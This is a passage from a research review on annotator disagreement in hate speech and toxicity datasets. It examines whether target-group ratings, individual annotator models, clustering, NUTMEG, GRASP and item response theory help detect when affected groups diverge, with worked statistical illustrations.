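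These comparisons can show that a rule deserves another look, but not what the rule should be. A platform may allow degrading jokes because it wants to restrict as little speech as possible. "Allowed" would then be the correct label for a degrading joke about gay people, and gay users who disagreed would be objecting to the policy.

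## The case for modelling individuals instead of groups

A target-group flag compares the average in-group rating with everyone else's. If four gay annotators rate the joke 0, 0, 4 and 4, their average is 2, a rating that none of them gave. Some researchers think that people who share a demographic trait generally rate so differently that the group's average is a poor predictor of its members' ratings, and that a model should learn how each person rates instead.

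*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) warns against the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from a fact about their group. It gives the example of white annotators, who may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic. It doesn't follow that any particular white annotator does so.

A real difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting individuals. Suppose gay annotators rate jokes about gay people 1.4 on average and other annotators rate them 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen gay annotator will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen annotator who isn't gay only about 59% of the time. If 9% of annotators are gay, whether an annotator is gay explains about 1% of the variance in ratings.

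### Adding groups to a model of individuals

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used 22,360 of the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected, with 111,780 ratings from 5,002 annotators. They counted ratings of 2 or more as "toxic". They then compared three versions of Davani and colleagues' model, which has a separate output layer for each annotator:

- The first version had only the individual layers.
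- The second added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, which all annotators in that group shared.
- The third had the same extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

The random version is a control. Extra layers can improve a model by adding parameters, and if that explains the improvement, random groups should help as much as real ones. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic", on a scale of 0 to 100.

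| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant gains for education or sexual orientation either. Gay and lesbian annotators' average score rose by several points with real groups, but the group was small and its scores varied widely between runs.

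The baseline in this experiment had already learned from about 17 of each person's ratings, so the result shows that group membership adds little once a model has learned how someone rates. Membership may still help when nothing else is known about a person, as is often the case when a developer wants to predict how gay readers will react to a post.

The researchers also tested one trait at a time on toxic comments of every kind. They expected group layers to help more if the comments were about the groups in the model.

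### Descriptions that work as name tags

Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined several traits and also tested predictions for new people. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. The ratings came from five datasets about intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions were given only the text. Others were also given the annotator's race, age, gender and education, their ID number, or both.

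When the test used new texts but annotators the model had already seen, the demographic descriptions improved predictions on all five tasks. ID numbers improved them much more, and adding descriptions to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the test used new annotators, descriptions had a negligible effect. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate, for instance, it should have predicted the ratings of new older women better.

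The researchers then compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one. The descriptions helped mainly with the unique annotators, and they seem to have worked by identifying individuals. If only one annotator is an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, a model can use that description to learn her labelling habits without learning anything about Asian women in general.

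This strengthens the suspicion that Fleisig and colleagues' model gained much of its accuracy by recognising individuals, since nearly every description it used belonged to only one person.

The evidence on ID codes still conflicts. They made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions worse but were the most useful information in *Beyond Demographics*. That paper does not resolve the conflict, though its model is much larger, which may have helped it learn from arbitrary numbers.

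The studies also differ in other ways that could produce both results:

- **Baseline.** Fleisig and colleagues started from a model that knew nothing about the annotator, while the 2023 study started from one that had already learned each annotator's habits.
- **Features.** Fleisig and colleagues' descriptions included politics, religion and opinions about toxic content, which are probably closer to how someone rates than age or education.
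- **Metric.** Suppose a comment's true rating is 1 and a better model predicts 0.9 instead of 0.4. The error falls from 0.6 to 0.1. But if every rating below 2 counts as "not toxic", both predictions are equally correct.

The five tasks in *Beyond Demographics* may also understate how much group membership affects hate speech ratings. Xu and Jurgens point out that demographic traits explain ratings less consistently on less socially charged tasks, such as sentiment.

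Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same source of comments as the 2023 study but reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each annotator, and that combinations of traits are more informative than single traits. Their method represents each annotator as a list of numbers based on all of their traits. During training, it moves two annotators' lists closer together when they agree about a text and further apart when they disagree.

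The size of the improvement depends heavily on which language model processes the text. The table compares their method with a text-only model trained on majority labels. The scores are F1 for individual annotators' labels, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Dataset and language model | Text only | Text and traits |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 |
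| Hate speech, Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| Hate speech, RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 |

Zhang and Çöltekin's main results use Sentence-BERT, and the text-only model did badly with it. With RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech is smaller than the variation between training runs. Some of the improvement could also come from the model recognising individual annotators, because the researchers split the data by text rather than by annotator. Going by their counts, all but one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test set were also in the training set.

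Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, ran a cleaner test on Kumar and colleagues' comments by training on half of the annotators and testing on the other half. Adding eighteen demographic variables to the text gave at most a small, statistically insignificant improvement. Showing the model some of a test annotator's other ratings improved its predictions significantly.

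They also had a language model read a person's ratings and write a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain those ratings, such as tolerance of profanity or discomfort with stereotyping. These profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Having a new annotator rate a few sample posts is therefore likely to help predict their later ratings more than a longer demographic questionnaire would.

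### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

If gay annotators disagree with each other, even perfect predictions of each annotator's labels would not produce a single group opinion. Such disagreement is especially likely over reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group now use to express pride or solidarity.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* used 21 annotators from the communities concerned. Six rated posts containing an anti-gay slur (the f-word), six rated posts containing the n-word, and nine rated posts containing the b-word, with 100 posts per slur. They answered questions about how the post's author used the word, and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group and if its author did not.

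The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If random pairs of answers would differ 50% of the time and the annotators' answers differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

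Overall alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, far below the 0.80 that researchers usually consider high. These figures appear to be averages over seven questions, one of them optional, so the results for individual questions are more informative.

| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
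| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is not? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may not indicate a real dispute. If nearly all annotators would report a post by an outsider, chance alone would produce little disagreement, and a few dissenting answers would bring alpha down to zero. The other figures for reporting are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that a flag based on one gay annotator's rating of a post with the f-word would often change if another gay annotator rated it.

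Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One person thought a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another found it nonsensical. Interviews with seven of the annotators also revealed differences in personal history. A trans interviewee didn't use the f-word because they felt it belonged more to cisgender gay men, so they considered themselves an outsider to it. In a dataset with one category for all LGBTQ people, this interviewee and a cisgender gay man would both count as in-group annotators. The same interviewee said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response."

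The study's small sample limits how far these findings apply. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, networks whose members are unusually well educated and familiar with AI, and they do not claim that the results generalise. Of 54 people who completed the screening survey, 21 finished the task. Some annotators were not native English speakers, and none received training. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show whether members of these communities agree with each other less than other people do. Posts with reclaimed slurs are also probably harder to judge than most posts about the same groups.

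### Having the experience and using it

Group membership may also fail to predict ratings because annotators don't always draw on their experience when they rate. In *Activating the Annotator*, 104 people each rated ten of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, on a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers recruited half of the annotators for relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion, and half for not having it.

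Before rating the posts, 60 participants read a short story about a related dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them about their own experience, usually over five turns, and summarised their answers in the first person. They could reread the summary while rating. The other 44 participants only rated the posts.

Recruiting people for relevant experience made no significant difference to their harm ratings (p = .61, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 61% of the time). Asking people to recall their experience in a conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029) and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%.

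This result is only weak evidence that annotators' demographic information is nearly useless. With 52 people in each recruitment group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The recruitment categories were also much broader than a target group. People recruited for experience of minority religions could be Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim or Jewish, whichever religion a post was about. Those recruited for the posts about gender and sexuality could be gay men or straight women, so we can infer little from the result about how gay annotators rate posts about gay people.

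The effect of the conversation may not be genuine either. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have given higher harm ratings because they sensed that the study expected them to. As evidence against this, they report that agreement was lower after the conversation (alpha = 0.066) than without it (alpha = 0.111). If everyone had responded to the same expectation, agreement should have risen. But it could also have fallen if only some participants tried to meet that expectation.

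The written reasons are better evidence that the conversation changed how people judged the posts. In a subsample of 24 participants, about half of the reasons given after the conversation drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with about a fifth of those given without a conversation. People sometimes drew on experience that the researchers had not recruited for, such as their class or the region where they grew up. Some cited their background to explain why they considered a post less harmful.

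If the effect is real, a gay annotator who rates the joke quickly, among dozens of other posts, may rate it much as an outsider would. A target-group flag would then miss the joke even though the annotator belongs to the target group.

### Grouping annotators by how they rate

Another option is to group people by their ratings. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this without any demographic information:

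1. For each pair of annotators, measure how often they agree on the posts that both have labelled, correcting for chance.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to put annotators who tend to agree into the same group. The researchers usually used three groups.
3. Give each post one label per group, usually by a vote within the group.
4. Train a model to predict each group's label, and take a vote among the predictions.

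Suppose the gay annotator and two straight annotators all recognise coded slurs, and the algorithm puts the three of them in one group. That group gets one of the three votes, however few members it has. The other two groups can still outvote it, but a developer could flag any post on which one group disagrees sharply with the rest.

Belay and colleagues tried the method on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Six of their hate speech datasets had enough annotators for clustering. On five of these, the best model of groups beat the best model of individuals by 0.6 to 8.4 points of macro F1. They attribute this partly to annotators who rated too few posts for a model to learn their habits. However, they scored all the models against majority labels. A model that correctly predicted a small group's dissent would get no credit for it, so these scores can't show whether clustering preserves minority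 views.

The method also needs annotators to have rated many of the same posts. In Kumar and colleagues' data, each set of comments went to the same five people, so most pairs of annotators rated none of the same comments. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping people by their value profiles. On these comments, four such groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping, which was by how important people considered religion. But the groups lost much of the information in the individual profiles, which suggests that most people don't fit well into a few types.

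A group formed this way may be unrelated to the people a post is about. When Sorensen and colleagues' method divided raters of chatbot conversations into two groups, the split was mainly between people who tolerate offensive language and people who are sensitive to it. If the sensitive group rates the joke 3, it may give most rude jokes the same rating.

If developers rely on the epistemic argument, it still makes sense to group together everyone who recognises coded slurs, gay or straight, but they have to know which annotators are gay if they rely on the normative argument.

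### What a group average can still do

Defenders of the target-group flag can accept most of this evidence. A platform usually makes one decision about a post for all its readers, so it needs to know how many gay readers find the joke degrading, or how strongly they react on average, rather than which ones do. In the earlier example, the gap of 0.4 between gay and other annotators was almost no help in predicting how an individual would react. But with 200 annotators in each group, the same gap would be more than three times its standard error, and so very unlikely to be due to chance.

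Averages can also be reliable when individual ratings are not. If alpha is 0.2 and roughly measures the reliability of one person's rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k people as 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)). That reliability is 0.56 for five people and 0.8 for sixteen. Low agreement about reclaimed slurs is therefore a strong argument against relying on one or two in-group annotators, but a weaker one against averaging the ratings of sixteen.

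Groups do seem to differ on average, as insiders and outsiders did in *ModelCitizens*. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently helped explain why some toxicity and hate speech ratings were polarised, even when few annotators came from a given group.

A model can also predict the difference between groups directly. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults to predict which groups will view an image more favourably. The traits that divided people varied by image. Political images are likely to divide people by party more sharply than jokes divide them by sexual orientation, so the approach may not work as well for hate speech.

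The studies that found little benefit from demographics may also have missed an improvement on comments about the annotators' own groups. Suppose 3% of comments are about gay people. Then only 3% of gay annotators' ratings are of comments about their own group, and a model could predict all of those correctly without improving its overall score for gay annotators by much. Zhang and Çöltekin raise a similar concern about their own data, in which annotators received posts at random. Their test sets included only 64 ratings by nonbinary people for hate speech and 86 for toxicity. They recommend having all annotators label a shared set of posts that are likely to cause disputes.

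Disagreement within a group can also be informative. Fleisig and colleagues argue that a post that divides people with relevant experience may need particular care. Their model's rough variance predictions are a first attempt to find such posts.

A developer can model individuals and still flag the target group's dissent. With a system like Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, the developer could predict how each gay annotator in the pool would rate the joke, using group membership only to decide whose predictions to include. If half the predictions were 0 and half were 4, the average would still be high enough to flag the joke, but the spread would be a reason to send it to a reviewer and leave the label unchanged for now.

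## How often target groups diverge, in which direction, and how much is chance

A group's average rating can shift on particular posts even if group membership tells us little about any one annotator. How useful a target-group flag is depends on how often that shift is large, and on how often a large gap appears by chance between raters who don't really differ. Goyal and colleagues provide the best evidence on both, because they collected as many ratings from inside each group as from outside it.

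### Three pools of five raters

The researchers had three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35 rate the same 25,500 news comments: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool, on a scale of −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) and 1 (not toxic). Raters first had to pass a screening test. The researchers left ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the test to avoid teaching raters a "correct" answer.

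The pools' average toxicity ratings differed by a point or more on about one comment in eight. The table also gives the control pool's odds of choosing a more severe rating, divided by each in-group pool's odds. A ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Gap of a point or more, African American pool | Gap of a point or more, LGBTQ pool | Odds ratio, control to African American | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ |
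|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 12.4% | 12.5% | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Insult | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Identity attack | 5.7% | 6.2% | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Profanity | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Only the toxicity question had four answers. The others had three, so a one-point gap on those covers half of the scale.

Most of the average differences are small, but they may be larger on comments that mention the target group. The ratios cover all 25,500 comments, and two thirds of those did not mention the group. If the whole difference between the LGBTQ and control pools on identity attacks came from the third of comments that mentioned LGBTQ people, the LGBTQ pool's odds would be about 35% higher on those comments, compared with about 10% overall. Goyal and colleagues don't report that breakdown. Their regression also didn't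 estimate a separate effect for each rater, so a few unusually strict people in one pool could make a small difference look statistically significant.

Comments that mention an identity seem only slightly more likely to produce large gaps. They made up 71% of the comments with a gap of a point or more, but the researchers chose the sample so that two thirds of all comments mentioned one of the two groups. If the 71% refers to mentions of the same two groups, large gaps occurred on about 13% of the comments that mentioned them and 11% of those that didn't. Goyal and colleagues compare the 71% with about 49% among comments with no gap, and take the difference as support for using in-group raters on comments that mention an identity. But the 49% is probably low because many comments with no gap were so harmless that every rater chose "not toxic".

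### Which pool sees more toxicity

Target groups rate some comments as more toxic than control raters do and others as less toxic, and the distributions Goyal and colleagues plot are roughly symmetrical. All five control raters called a sarcastic remark toxic ("he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist"), but none of the African American raters did. All five LGBTQ raters objected to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour, and no control rater did.

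The control pool rated more of the disputed comments toxic than the in-group pools did. Goyal and colleagues report 7.2% for the control pool and 4.5% for the African American pool, and 6.6% and 5.3% in the LGBTQ comparison. The paper describes these as shares of the disputed comments, but they are probably shares of all comments. The researchers counted a comment as toxic when a pool's average rating was below 0. Because the scale stops at 1, a one-point gap between two pools nearly always puts at least one average below 0. Nearly every disputed comment should therefore count as toxic for at least one pool, and 7.2% and 4.5% add up to almost all of the 12.4% of comments that were disputed.

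On that reading, the control pool called about 58% of the disputed comments in the African American comparison toxic, compared with about 36% for the African American pool. A target-group flag on these comments would more often have supported leaving a comment up than taking it down. This is compatible with the LGBTQ pool's slightly higher odds of calling a comment toxic overall, because many differences of less than a point can outweigh fewer large ones.

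*Variationist* (2024) illustrates the same tendency in a different dataset. To demonstrate its software, the paper examined which words predicted the label "hate speech" for different annotators. The word "gay" predicted the label more strongly for straight annotators than for gay and bisexual ones, perhaps because straight annotators sometimes treat the word itself as a sign of hate. The example includes no significance test, so it is only suggestive.

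### What chance would produce

Suppose the LGBTQ and control populations have the same mix of opinions about a comment. Five people from each would still give different averages, because people within each population disagree. "Chance" here includes who happened to rate the comment, not only careless clicks. In HateXplain, annotators who chose different labels had mostly highlighted the same words, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement.

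If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the gap between two averages of five is

s × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.63s

When s is 0.7, the standard error is 0.44, so a one-point gap is 2.3 standard errors from zero. Under a normal approximation, chance alone would produce a gap of a point or more on about 2% of comments. When s is 1, it would do so on about 11%. These figures are only an illustration, but depending on the spread, chance could explain anything from a sixth of the 12.4% to nearly all of it.

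The paper doesn't report how much the ratings of each comment varied. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, the median variance of a comment's ratings was 0.8, so s was about 0.9, which would give a chance rate of 8%. But they used a five-point scale and deliberately chose contentious comments.

A single typical value of s can also mislead, because chance gaps occur mostly on contested comments. If everyone in both populations would choose "not toxic", there can be no gap. If 20% of each population would choose "toxic" and the rest "not toxic", an exact calculation gives a 4% chance of a gap of a point or more. If 40% would choose "toxic", the chance is 10%. Chance alone could therefore produce 11% or 12% only if most comments in the dataset were quite contested.

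Comments that mention neither group offer another way to estimate the effect of chance. African American and control raters have less reason to differ over these, yet large gaps still occurred on about 11% of them. If chance produced all of those gaps and was equally strong on comments about identity, only about 2 percentage points of the 13% for identity comments would reflect a real difference over identity. That estimate may be too low, because the two pools could truly differ on some comments that mention neither group, such as those about crime or politics. But raters within each pool may also disagree more about identity comments, in which case chance would explain even more of the gaps on them.

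Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it should push the African American pool's average above the control pool's as often as below it. On the reading above, the control pool called about 1,840 of the disputed comments toxic and the African American pool about 1,150, a split far too uneven to arise if each comment were independently as likely to go one way as the other. A few lenient raters who each judged thousands of comments could still have caused it.

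A complete split between the two pools is unlikely for any one comment, but chance can produce several in a large dataset. If a comment has five raters from each pool, five of the ten call it toxic, and pool membership has nothing to do with it, the chance that all five belong to the same pool is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. The researchers picked their examples from 25,500 comments. If 2,500 of those had five "toxic" ratings out of ten, about 20 would split completely by chance. The examples are persuasive mainly because their content explains why the pools would disagree.

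Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 annotations, so a researcher could settle much of this by randomly splitting each comment's ten ratings into two sets of five and counting the large gaps between the sets. Repeating this many times would give the chance rate for the actual comments without assuming a value for s.

### Shuffling the raters

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, use a more careful version of this shuffle to test whether a group has its own way of rating. They start from two measures:

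- Within-group agreement is Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of raters who both belong to the group.
- Cross-group agreement is the equivalent figure for pairs in which one rater belongs to the group and the other does not.

The group association index is the level of agreement within a group divided by the group's level of agreement with everyone else. If gay raters agree with each other at 0.24 and with everyone else at 0.20, the index is 1.2. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, so group membership doesn't explain any of the disagreement. An index below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with each other.

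To test whether an index of 1.2 could be chance, the method shuffles the demographic descriptions among the raters, leaving their answers unchanged, and recalculates the index after each shuffle. Someone who rated 300 posts as a gay man might become a straight woman with the same 300 ratings. If only 2% of the shuffled datasets have an index above 1.2, the result is unlikely to be chance. The method shuffles people instead of single ratings because one unusually strict person affects every post they rate, and a test that treated those ratings as independent would find too many differences.

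Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to two datasets. In the first, 104 US raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. Of the five racial and ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a significant index (1.14), while Black raters had 1.06 and white raters 0.91. Differences were larger when race and gender were combined. The index was 1.26 for white men, 0.75 for white women and 0.54 for Asian women. An index below 1 means that raters agreed more with people outside their group than with people in it.

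The second dataset is closer to hate speech. About 4,300 people from eight world regions rated how offensive 4,554 social media posts were, with roughly 24 ratings per post. Region made a clear difference, with an index of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for western Europe. The index for women was only 1.02, which was not significant.

A group can have a high index without shared insight. White men in the chatbot study agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The index also covers a whole dataset, so it could be close to 1 for gay raters even if they diverged sharply on the few posts about gay people. A developer deciding whether a target-group flag is worthwhile should calculate the index on posts about that group alone, which neither analysis did.

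The same shuffle shows why one in-group rating is weak evidence about a single post. In the joke example, one of the five annotators is gay, and he gave the only 3. If the description "gay" were assigned to one of the five at random, it would go to the annotator who gave the 3 one time in five. For any post with one in-group rating out of five, this probability can't fall below 20%, however extreme the rating. With four in-group and four other ratings, a complete split in either direction has a probability of 2 in 70, or about 3%.

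### Telling dissent from unreliable annotators

Shuffling tests whether a group differs but doesn't indicate which labels to trust. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG for that purpose. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it estimates how reliable each annotator is, but it judges annotators against their own group instead of against everyone. It assumes that annotators produce labels as follows:

1. Each item has one true label for each group, so a joke can be "offensive" for gay annotators and "not offensive" for straight ones.
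2. Each annotator has a competence θ between 0 and 1. On any item, the annotator pays attention with probability θ.
3. An annotator who pays attention gives their own group's true label.
4. An annotator who doesn't pay attention picks a label according to personal habit, such as nearly always clicking "not offensive". Ivey and colleagues call this "spam", whether or not it is deliberate.

The model then estimates the most plausible combination of true labels, competences and habits from the observed labels. If several gay annotators call the same 30 jokes offensive and everyone else calls them harmless, the model can fit this pattern by giving the groups different true labels. If one gay annotator objects to 30 jokes and the other gay annotators don't, it will rate him as unreliable.

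This only works if several members of the group rated some of the same items. If there is only one gay annotator, his answers define his group's "truth", and there are no other members' answers to compare them with.

On simulated data, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence. The correlation was 0.58 for a similar model with a single true label for everyone.

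Ivey and colleagues' simulations also show how accuracy depends on the size of the group. The groups disagreed on 20% of items, and the spam rate was 10%. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item recovered its true label 92% of the time. When it made up 10%, matching that accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item. On average, about 1.5 labels per item come from the minority in the first case, and at least as many in the second. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group rather than simply collecting more labels.

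In practice, NUTMEG may need more than the one or two in-group labels per item suggested by the simulation, which assumes that every attentive member of a group gives the same answer. The annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* agreed only weakly about slurs aimed at their own communities. NUTMEG also overestimates how often groups disagree when real disagreement is rare, so it would tend to find divergence that isn't there if target groups diverge on only a few percent of posts.

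The evidence from real data is mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how demographic groups would label texts, and tested them on ratings from new annotators. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to the groups' ratings than those trained on majority votes or all the raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to hate speech, there was no significant difference. The researchers think this is because the groups did not differ systematically in those data. The groups were based on gender, age, race and education, and the texts were not chosen because they were about those groups, so the result doesn't show what happens when people rate posts about their own group.

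### Strict annotators and annotators who react to attacks on their own group

An annotator may rate the joke 3 because it is about gay people or because he rates everything harshly. A model can tell these apart only if it also has his ratings of other posts. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus makes this possible. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and had 11,143 US annotators answer ten questions about them, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Annotators also said which groups each comment targeted and described their own identities.

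Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. In this corpus, the comment takes the pupil's place, and the model also estimates how strict each annotator is:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that an annotator chooses answer k over the next milder answer. On the right side:

- θ is how hateful the comment is (and has nothing to do with the θ in NUTMEG).
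- δ is how extreme the question is. It is high for genocide and low for disrespect.
- α is the annotator's severity. Confusingly, a high value means that the annotator needs more convincing before calling something hateful.
- τ_k is how hard it is to move up to answer k from the one below.

Suppose θ − δ − τ_k is 0.5. An annotator with a severity of 0 has a 62% probability of choosing the more hateful of the two answers (odds of e^0.5, or 1.65). For an annotator with a severity of 1, the probability is 38%. The two will often disagree, even though both use the scale consistently. Kennedy and colleagues therefore don't require annotators to agree, only to interpret the questions consistently.

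The severity of two annotators can be compared only if shared comments connect them. Each annotator rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that other annotators also rated. The researchers assigned the other 20 in overlapping batches. They report 94% reliability for both the comments' scores and the differences in severity between annotators.

### How sensitive annotators are to attacks on their own group

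In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the corpus to ask whether people find a comment more hateful when it targets their own race. Their three tests all account for how hateful a comment is and how strict the annotator is in general.

In the first, they estimated each annotator's severity twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. The difference between the two is the annotator's lean. When the target was Black rather than white, the typical Black annotator's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high, and the typical white annotator's were 0.97 times as high. Leans varied widely within both groups. They also differed significantly by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education.

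The second test looked for individual annotators with a significant lean, and found none in most cases. Many annotators could still have a moderate lean that the test missed. The analysis used 27,019 sets of ratings and 4,276 annotators, or about six comments each at most, which is too few to detect a moderate lean in one person.

The third test covered eight racial groups at once. Most were more likely than expected to see hate in comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx annotators, although there was plenty of data on them.

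White annotators' greater sensitivity to comments about white people complicates the epistemic argument. If a group's greater sensitivity shows that it understands attacks on itself, the same should apply to white annotators. If their sensitivity is only self-protection, some of the other groups' may be too. Sachdeva and colleagues deal with this through a value judgement. They welcome sensitivity that protects marginalised groups, reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy, and suggest retraining majority annotators when necessary to match minority annotators' sensitivity. That position is reasonable if the aim is to protect people who face more harm, but it relies on the normative argument because the ratings cannot support it.

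The question annotators are asked also affects whether a gap appears. More than 50 people rated a comment claiming that women don't need to be funny to have sex. Women found it significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but the two groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A flag for disagreement would therefore have marked the comment if it used the insult ratings, but not if it used the hate speech ratings.

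In this corpus, annotators tend to be more sensitive to attacks on their own group, but in Goyal and colleagues' study the in-group pools rated the disputed comments as less toxic than the control pool did. The most likely explanation is that the two datasets contain different kinds of comments. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected many comments that were likely to be hateful. Goyal and colleagues collected news comments that mention a group, including sarcasm about bigots and expressions of sympathy. A platform's own mix of posts will therefore affect whether the target group in its flagged cases tends to see more hate than the majority or less.

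Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, examined which kinds of language cause the difference. They converted each comment targeting people of colour into a list of numbers based on its words, then tested whether the link between wording and hate speech scores depended on the annotator's race. It did, but the effect was small. After allowing for what white annotators and annotators of colour had in common, the difference in how they responded to wording explained 1.9% of the remaining variance. White annotators also gave slightly higher scores overall.

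White annotators' scores depended more on explicit signs of hostility, such as words for attacks and disease. Scores from annotators of colour depended more on language that requires context, including Spanish-language arguments within a community. Insiders may be noticing things that outsiders miss, but the themes changed when the researchers used a different set of word representations, and they advise treating the themes as ideas for further study. They also treated every rating as independent, which probably overstates the result's statistical significance.

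*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the model to place nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on the same scale as people. All nine found hate more readily than the median human annotator. Allowing for that general tendency, they were mostly less ready than expected to find it in comments targeting gay people and more ready in comments targeting Muslims. If a language model supplies the "majority" rating of a joke about gay people, its relative leniency on such comments may therefore explain part of the gap between its rating and a gay annotator's.

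### How many in-group ratings a flag needs

With n in-group ratings and m others, the standard error is s × √(1/n + 1/m), which is 1.12s for one in-group rating and four others. With the typical spread in Kumar and colleagues' data, that is one point, so a one-point threshold would flag about 32% of posts on which the two groups don't differ.

The table below uses the same hundred posts as the earlier illustration of flag accuracy, ten with a true gap of 1.5 points and ninety with none. It assumes that s is 1 and the threshold is one point. The normal approximation is rough for very small pools.

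| In-group and other ratings per post | True gaps flagged, out of 10 | False flags, out of 90 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 6.7 | 33 | 17% |
| 3 and 3 | 7.3 | 20 | 27% |
| 5 and 5 | 7.9 | 10 | 43% |
| 10 and 10 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 79% |
| 20 and 20 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 99% |

The number of ratings needed rises with the square of s. If s is 0.7, five ratings on each side work about as well as ten do here. A sensible minimum for drawing strong conclusions from a gap on a single post is therefore five to ten ratings from the group and a similar number from outside it. Posts that divide the group itself, such as those with reclaimed slurs, need more.

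Drawing annotators at random is an expensive way to get enough in-group ratings. If a group makes up 9% of the pool, getting ten in-group ratings for each post would take about 110 annotators per post. Goyal and colleagues avoided this by recruiting each group separately.

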